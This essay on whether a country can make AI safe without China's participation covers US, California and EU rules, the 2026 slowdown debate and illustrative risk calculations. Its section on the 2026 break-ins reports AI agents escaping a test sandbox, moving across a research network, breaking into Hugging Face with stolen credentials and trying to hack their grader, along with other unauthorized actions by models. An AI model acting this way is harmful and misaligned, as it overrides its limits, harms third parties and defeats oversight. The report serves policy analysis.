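# Can a national AI safety regime work without international participation? The argument and the US-China case

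## What a national AI safety regime is and what it would mean for one to work

A national AI safety regime is the set of laws, executive orders, agency powers and government-backed commitments that one country uses to try to reduce the dangers from advanced AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, groups those dangers into misuse (such as using a model to help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon), malfunction (a model behaves harmfully or, in the extreme case, humans lose control of it) and systemic effects such as mass job loss. Safety rules deal mainly with misuse and malfunction.

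A state writes AI safety rules for the people and companies under its jurisdiction, but models and the harm they cause cross borders easily. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether a national regime can work if other countries with powerful models don't take part, partly because they mean different things by "work".

### Basic terms

Most of the rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also develop frontier models.

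A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some companies keep this file on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, which allows the companies to watch for abuse, add filters or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards. The lawyer Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. A government can still order the company to take down its own copy, but that doesn't remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

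Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI, they have mainly covered advanced chips and the tools for making them, and since June 2026 the US government has applied them to models as well. American officials can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export.

### What a regime can contain

Testing before release is the most familiar component. Government or independent evaluators get a model before the public does and try to make it do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, runs these tests by agreement with the companies. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank wary of regulation, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024. GigaLaw's *Google,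 Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026. Such tests miss dangers that the evaluators don't look for, and a bad result is useful only if someone can act on it.

Incident reporting obliges developers to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm or comes close to it. A legal duty to report matters most for incidents a company would rather keep quiet. The idea gained some urgency in 2026, when Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorization during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

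Security rules require developers to protect model weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and do anything with it that a user of an open-weight model can. Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it happens. They give companies a reason to be careful without officials having to specify how, but the incentive is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth.

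Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model (or, in stricter versions, train one) until an authority approves. Licensing is the most divisive component. Supporters want someone outside the company to make the decision while harm can still be prevented. The James Madison Institute objects that whoever governs next will end up using any such approval requirement as a tool of political power. It prefers that companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. A power to halt is narrower, because an authority can order a model off the market once it has found a danger but need not approve every release. This power works well on a model that runs on its developer's servers but poorly on one whose weights are already public.

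### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. It has an executive order, a set of voluntary promises, an improvised use of export law, and state legislation.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. Only cyber capability triggers the process, so a model with alarming skill in biology but none in hacking would fall outside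 it. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its statutory power over exports to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning use prompts to get around their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's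 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

The episode set off an argument about what kind of regime the country now has. The Center for American Progress calls it licensing in all but name. Its best evidence is that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and waited until July for the go-ahead for a broad launch. This shows that Washington can delay a release. It is less clear whether the government could delay a company willing to sue, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went to court. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and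 wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials acted after release, without formal testing or any agreed threshold, under a law meant for something else.

Outsiders can't easily judge the voluntary framework that grew out of the June order because the administration has reportedly kept it confidential since finishing it in early August. On September 9, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may still share models with foreign governments.

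The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of six companies on September 29, is public and only two pages long. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino describes it, the signatories accepted four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to outside systems
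- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called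 the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is less ambitious but legally binding. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives California no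 power to approve a model or stop its release. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal in July as not yet enacted.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act works much like a national regime because it applies directly in all 27 member countries. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

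For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need a licence from the Commission to release a model, but they have duties that it can enforce afterward. The rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered, but exclude military and national security uses.

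On paper, the Commission has the compulsory powers that the US government lacks. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, and in June the US government took a frontier model offline worldwide by sending a letter.

### Three meanings of "effective"

A regime is effective if things go better with it than they would have gone without it. The trouble is in saying which things. Three standards are in common use:

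1. Developer safety: companies under the state's jurisdiction build and run their models more safely than they otherwise would.
2. Public protection: the country's own people face less harm from AI, whoever built the model and wherever the attacker sits.
3. World risk: the total danger to people everywhere falls, after counting how developers and governments in other countries respond.

The American review framework could ensure that American developers release safe models and still fail to protect the public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration left open models out of the framework, which depends on developers' cooperation and does not cover labs in adversarial nations. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. Even if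 every American company took part and government testers caught every dangerous hacking ability before release, a criminal could still download one of these Chinese models and use it to attack an American hospital.

Another part of the same June order could protect the public without requiring AI companies to train or guard their models differently. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the distribution of patches. Once a hospital has installed a patch, an attacker can't use that flaw against it, whichever country's model found the flaw. Some of the benefit spreads abroad, because foreigners run much of the same software. Other measures in the order, such as defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, help only Americans.

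The withdrawal of Fable 5 may have improved developer safety while having little effect on world risk. It led to additional safeguards at Anthropic and a promise of earlier government testing. But *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If he is right, the withdrawal barely hindered a determined attacker. Cody is an opinion writer judging what rival models could do in June, and someone who thought Anthropic's models were well ahead in hacking would conclude that the withdrawal reduced risk more.

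How much the standards differ depends on the danger. A country can patch its own banks against cyberattacks while its neighbours' banks stay exposed, so it may protect its own public without much reducing the risk to the world. The standards are nearly the same for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that no one can control, because a country can prepare for either but can't count on the harm staying abroad.

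The United States and China are the central case because most frontier developers work in one country or the other, and China, which has AI rules of its own, lies outside whatever Washington requires of American companies. The two are also strategic rivals, and when American AI executives called in September 2026 for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer (2026) recount in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

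## The argument that rules at home do little while a rival stays out

People who doubt that one country's AI rules can achieve much usually start from four premises:

1. Serious harms from AI cross borders.
2. A rival country has, or will soon have, models that can cause those harms.
3. The rival's developers do not work under comparable rules.
4. Safety rules slow AI development in the country that adopts them.

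In the American debate the rival is nearly always China. Some speakers conclude that rules at home are insufficient, others that they are useless, and others that they are harmful. These claims need different support:

| Claim | What it means | Premises it uses | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | A serious danger remains after the country adopts the rules | 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing more |
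| Useless | The total danger hardly falls | 1, 2 and 3 | The country's own developers cause little of the danger, or the danger moves abroad when the rules come in |
| Harmful | The country ends up worse off than with no rules | 2, 3 and 4 | The rival takes the lead as a result, and its lead is worse than the dangers the rules remove |

All of them also assume that the rival's developers won't voluntarily take equal care. The claim of harm doesn't need premise 1, because a rival with much better weapons is a threat even if its AI never has an accident.

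Domestic rules can be insufficient without being useless. Suppose, for illustration, that American models have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, that Chinese models independently have the same chance, and that either catastrophe would reach both countries. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 percent. American rules that halve the American risk would lower it to 14.5 percent. That is still alarming, so the rules are insufficient, but they are worth having if the 4.5-point reduction is worth more than they cost.

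To be useless, the same rules would have to raise the Chinese risk from 10 to about 14.7 percent. A larger increase would make everyone less safe. Such leakage (the loss of a rule's benefit because the activity moves to, or grows in, places without the rule) is possible, but it doesn't follow from the first three premises, because American caution doesn't by itself make Chinese developers careless. The rules could also be nearly useless without leakage if American models caused little of the danger. If the American risk were 1 percent instead of 10, halving it would lower the total only from 10.9 to about 10.5 percent.

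How much domestic rules achieve while a rival stays out depends on the danger. People blocked from misusing an American model can easily switch to an open Chinese model where one offers the same help. Accidents shift abroad much less, because preventing an American company from losing control of a model doesn't cause the same accident in Beijing. American companies also lead in capability, so they probably account for a large share of whatever danger comes from the newest abilities. The argument that domestic rules are useless is therefore fairly plausible for a cyberattack that an open-weight model can already support, but weak for an accident inside the most advanced laboratories.

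### The September 2026 slowdown debate

This became an active political question in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower progress. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long open letter.

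In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

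He did not ask for a halt. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. His plan had three steps:

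1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
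3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with attention to how hard compliance is to verify.

The letter also put a limit on American restraint, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary that quotes and summarizes the passage. Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, which he considered a grave danger for two reasons. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they could give China the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

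Amodei thinks domestic measures are insufficient, which is why his plan has a third step. He clearly sees some use in them, since Anthropic would otherwise have had no reason to go first. He also thinks restraint becomes harmful once it exceeds the lead over the rival.

The United States can therefore slow down only as far as its lead allows, and that lead may be small. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. *America First*, a newsletter essay on whether the United States could pace progress alone, puts Chinese models only months behind the frontier. If that is right, the United States can't gain the time he wanted by itself unless it first lengthens its lead. This helps to explain why he combines pacing with export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, he wrote that Washington should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding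 the line on export controls". Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 if they restrict Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips and stop them from distilling American models (training their own models on the output of better ones).

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes xAI, quickly said they agreed with the September letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them "more cautiously", according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman and Musk belong with Amodei in the "insufficient" camp, because they would not ask for an American slowdown if they thought it useless. It is less clear whether they also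 accept his limit. Hassabis probably belongs in that camp too, with more reservations. Leicht and Singer describe a more modest statement that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had already signed. It called for the tools needed for deliberate pacing, including ways for a company to prove that it is keeping its word.

The clearest statement that domestic measures are insufficient came later, from people who wanted far more restraint than Amodei did. On December 1, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei's November essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary.

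Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China, partly to show Beijing that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both men think that China matters and that a Chinese lead would be bad, but they disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and about whether pausing first would persuade China to negotiate or just use up the American lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sides with Amodei on the pause, because a country that halts progress may have to resume later from a worse position. But he also complains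 that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

### The claim that rules hand over the lead

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the best-known version of the claim that restraint is harmful. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN the day after Amodei's letter, as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). He wanted company leaders to meet with Congress and work out the right balance. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days later he went further, saying the companies could regulate themselves and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down."

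This was a poor answer to Amodei, who had proposed neither a moratorium nor a halt to training. Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but if slower American progress hands the lead to China, it does so whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while Congress takes years to repeal a law. That is a better reason to give the law a limit like Amodei's, or an expiry date, than to have no law.

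Self-regulation also faces a domestic version of the China problem. Leicht pointed out in September that not all of the frontier industry supported pacing, and that if even one major developer refuses, "we still face almost as much risk". Some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the others from coordinating. A government can solve this problem within its own country by binding every company at once, but no government can bind both the United States and China, so the corresponding remedy is an agreement between them. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI but expected Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

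The claim of harm depends on a value judgment that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has made publicly. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart in early September, he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Read literally, this would rule out almost any safety measure, because even a tiny added chance of a Chinese lead would outweigh any gain in safety.

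Bessent didn't apply the argument literally, since he held that losing the lead would be the worst outcome but that some safety measures don't risk it. In an October interview with Axios, he said that AI laboratories must own their risks and that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that he criticized "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable.

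That seems right, because rules differ a great deal in how much they slow anyone down. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in his own name.) Premise 4 is nearly true by definition for restraint. It is much weaker for incident reporting or embedded evaluators, which mainly help people evaluate risk. These also take staff time and sometimes cause delay, but they would decide who is ahead only if the lead were very narrow.

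Even if the United States slowed its AI development, China might not overtake it. *America First* points out that American companies warn that China could pass them, but also say that Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by learning from the output of public American models. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown would slow both countries, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese researchers have also pioneered techniques that American laboratories now use. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

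The same essay suggests that American companies could keep their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance internally. This would give foreign laboratories less to copy and criminals less to misuse. But it would do little about Amodei's main fear, recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before any release.

Bauschard disputes the other half of the claim, that a Chinese lead would be so bad. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI running in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. A better model also doesn't provide the minerals, components, factories and trained units that drones need. He says China would gain a serious advantage from a system that could attack American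 infrastructure in ways American defenders could neither detect nor counter, but not from a higher place on a general leaderboard.

He also finds Amodei's letter inconsistent, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as a tool that obeys the state when he discusses China. This objection is only partly fair, since Amodei's first worry about a Chinese lead was that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks. It does apply to his second worry, because a government can't dominate anyone with a system it doesn't control.

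Pursuing a lead may itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that he ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and lead to an arms race. These risks don't show that falling behind would be safe, but anyone who calls restraint harmful has to weigh them against the risks of falling behind.

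### Whether "China will not stop" is an excuse

Some critics suspect that China is mainly a pretext that politicians and companies can use to oppose any rule at all. Bauschard comes close to saying this when he warns against using "we must beat China" to justify rushing toward systems that may be unsafe. Goertzel's title implies that Amodei designed his slowdown to fail. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) notes that the executives who called for a slowdown were all still building what they said they feared. The White House science adviser had told them they were free to stop.

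Johnson's comments give the charge some support. His argument about China was against a moratorium, but he used it in an exchange about AI regulation in general. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, summarized him as saying that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. Competition with China doesn't support that much broader claim. A duty to report incidents or to protect model weights from theft doesn't give China the lead, and protecting weights helps to preserve the American lead.

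Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that people may have selfish reasons for saying something true. China had not agreed to slow down, although Singer thought it dismissed the idea more because of the state of its relations with Washington than because of a permanent position. Some people who worry about China still support rules. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted both guardrails to protect children, workers and national security and a policy that kept China from winning.

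Supporters of regulation can have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

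A better test than motive is whether the speaker will accept rules that give up little or none of the lead, and will say how large a lead would be enough to allow rules that give up more. Amodei does fairly well, since he proposed specific laws and tied the permissible slowdown to the size of the lead, although he has a large financial stake in the answer. Bessent passes in part, because he supported incident warnings but didn't say when the lead would be safe. Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that Johnson told CNN any action by Congress had "got to be done right". Johnson named no rule that he would support, and if no rule would ever satisfy him, his objection isn't really about China.

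## What a country can achieve on its own

Some dangers shrink whenever any one country takes more care. Others hardly shrink until the least careful country does, and there are a few that one country can deal with on everyone's behalf. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), described these patterns for public goods, meaning benefits such as flood protection that everyone shares no matter who pays for them:

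- Total: everyone gets the sum of the contributions. If ten factories each cut their smoke, the air improves by the ten cuts added together.
- Weakest link: everyone gets only the smallest contribution. A sea wall around an island protects it only as well as its lowest stretch does.
- Best shot: everyone gets the largest contribution. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine, it hardly matters how far the others got.

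### How the dangers of AI fit these patterns

The total risk of accidents inside laboratories is roughly the sum of the risks from each developer. A country that makes its own developers more careful reduces their part of that total, whatever other countries do.

Misuse of open-weight models is closer to the weakest-link pattern, because criminals can switch to whichever model has the fewest safeguards, provided it is capable enough for the job. As long as the best closed models can do things that no open model can, safeguards on the closed models keep those abilities away from criminals. A country whose companies lead can therefore delay this kind of misuse, even if it can't prevent it.

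Software patching is partly a best-shot problem, because a flaw found in one country can lead to a patch for users everywhere. But every hospital and bank has to install the patch for itself, and attackers look for the ones that haven't.

Loss of control is harder to classify. Each laboratory adds some chance of building a system that no one can control, so when every laboratory's risk is small, the total is roughly the sum of those risks. But if one laboratory is almost certain to fail, and its failure would affect everyone, care taken elsewhere achieves little. Suppose the American risk of catastrophe is *a*, the Chinese risk is *c*, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), so lowering *a* by one percentage point lowers the total risk by (1 − *c*) points. That is a reduction of 0.96 points if *c* is 4 percent, but only 0.1 points if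 *c* is 90 percent.

Leicht's warning about a single major developer that refuses to slow down is therefore right if that developer accounts for most of the danger. If the danger is spread over several companies, the others can still remove much of it.

Research on how to control AI partly fits the best-shot pattern too. A laboratory that finds a reliable method can publish it, and its rivals can use it without paying for the research if they are willing to adopt it and it works on their models.

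The patterns also affect countries' incentives. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little to public goods. The shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule, because someone who shirks also lowers the result for himself, and worse under the best-shot rule, because everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this and found what the theory predicted.

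So countries may have the best reason to match each other's efforts on the dangers they can do least about alone. This conclusion is tentative because the theory assumes that each party cares about the shared benefit and gains nothing when another falls behind. Rival governments may care about being ahead, and they may not agree that the danger is real.

### An illustrative calculation

The earlier example assumed that American and Chinese models pose equal risks. Most frontier developers are American, so suppose instead that over some period American models have a 16 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and Chinese models have a 4 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

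| Situation | American risk | Chinese risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American rules | 16% | 4% | 19.4% |
| American rules halve the risk at home | 8% | 4% | 11.7% |
| The same, but the Chinese risk doubles | 8% | 8% | 15.4% |

The first figure is 1 − (0.84 × 0.96), and the others follow in the same way. Even if the American rules caused the Chinese risk to double, everyone would be safer than with no rules. The rules would make everyone less safe only if they pushed the Chinese risk above about 12.3 percent, roughly three times its starting level.

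Some of the assumptions behind this calculation matter more than others. The assumption that the two risks are independent matters very little, because the rules remove about 8 percentage points however much the risks overlap. Suppose they overlapped completely, so that Chinese models caused a catastrophe only in cases where American models would have caused one too (both might share the same hidden defect, for example). The rules would then cut the total risk from 16 percent to 8. If the two catastrophes could never both happen, the rules would cut it from 20 percent to 12.

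How the risk is divided between the two countries matters far more. If the United States had the 4 percent and China the 16, halving the American risk would lower the total only from 19.4 to 17.7 percent. A rise in the Chinese risk from 16 to about 17.7 percent would cancel the gain. This is why people who think American laboratories are much more careful than Chinese ones tend to see less point in regulating them.

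The result also depends on how effective the rules are. If they cut the American risk by a tenth instead of a half, from 16 percent to 14.4 percent, the total falls to 17.8 percent, and a rise in the Chinese risk from 4 percent to about 5.8 percent is enough to cancel the gain. So leakage can cancel the benefit of weak but burdensome rules much more easily than that of strong ones.

Finally, the calculation treats all the danger as a single total, so it doesn't fit the misuse of open-weight models. It also doesn't estimate how likely China is to race or relax in response to American restraint.

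### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented AI accidents so far happened to American developers during their own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

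Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Preventing this incident did not require China's cooperation. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and was subject to state and federal law throughout, but the law covered too little. KQED points out that California's frontier AI law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Requiring tests before release would not necessarily have helped either, because a rule that applies only when a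 company is about to release a model comes too late for a prototype that escapes during testing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype for internal use, which the company never intended to release.

An American legislature could close both gaps by requiring developers to isolate and monitor dangerous tests and to report every escape, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

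State officials have meanwhile used older laws. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI at the start of August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

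According to Xinhua's summary, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, such incidents are much more common than the public record shows. The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Those penalties would be small for a company like OpenAI unless a court counted an enormous number of violations, so the orders probably matter more. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

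Anthropic found that its four incidents all happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment online. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal in tests of hacking ability. To find other cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe.

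A fifth incident is harder for a purely national regime to address. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. In this case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). American law can set the terms on which Anthropic, an American company, shares an unguarded model, but it can't control how a British agency runs its laboratory.

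Soon after the July attack, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from a test. It added that other developers, including Chinese ones, might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. A US law requiring developers to report such incidents would reveal those at American companies, but Americans still wouldn't know about accidents in China.

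### Rules that foreign developers follow to keep their customers

A government can influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. The "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, occurs when companies follow European rules in other countries too, or when other governments copy those rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict whether the AI Act would have this effect. The Act was then still a proposal and lacked its present duties for general-purpose models.

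A company facing a new European rule has to decide whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for other places. Siegmann and Anderljung listed five conditions that make a single compliant version more likely:

- The European market is large, and multinational companies dominate it.
- The European rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect.
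- European regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
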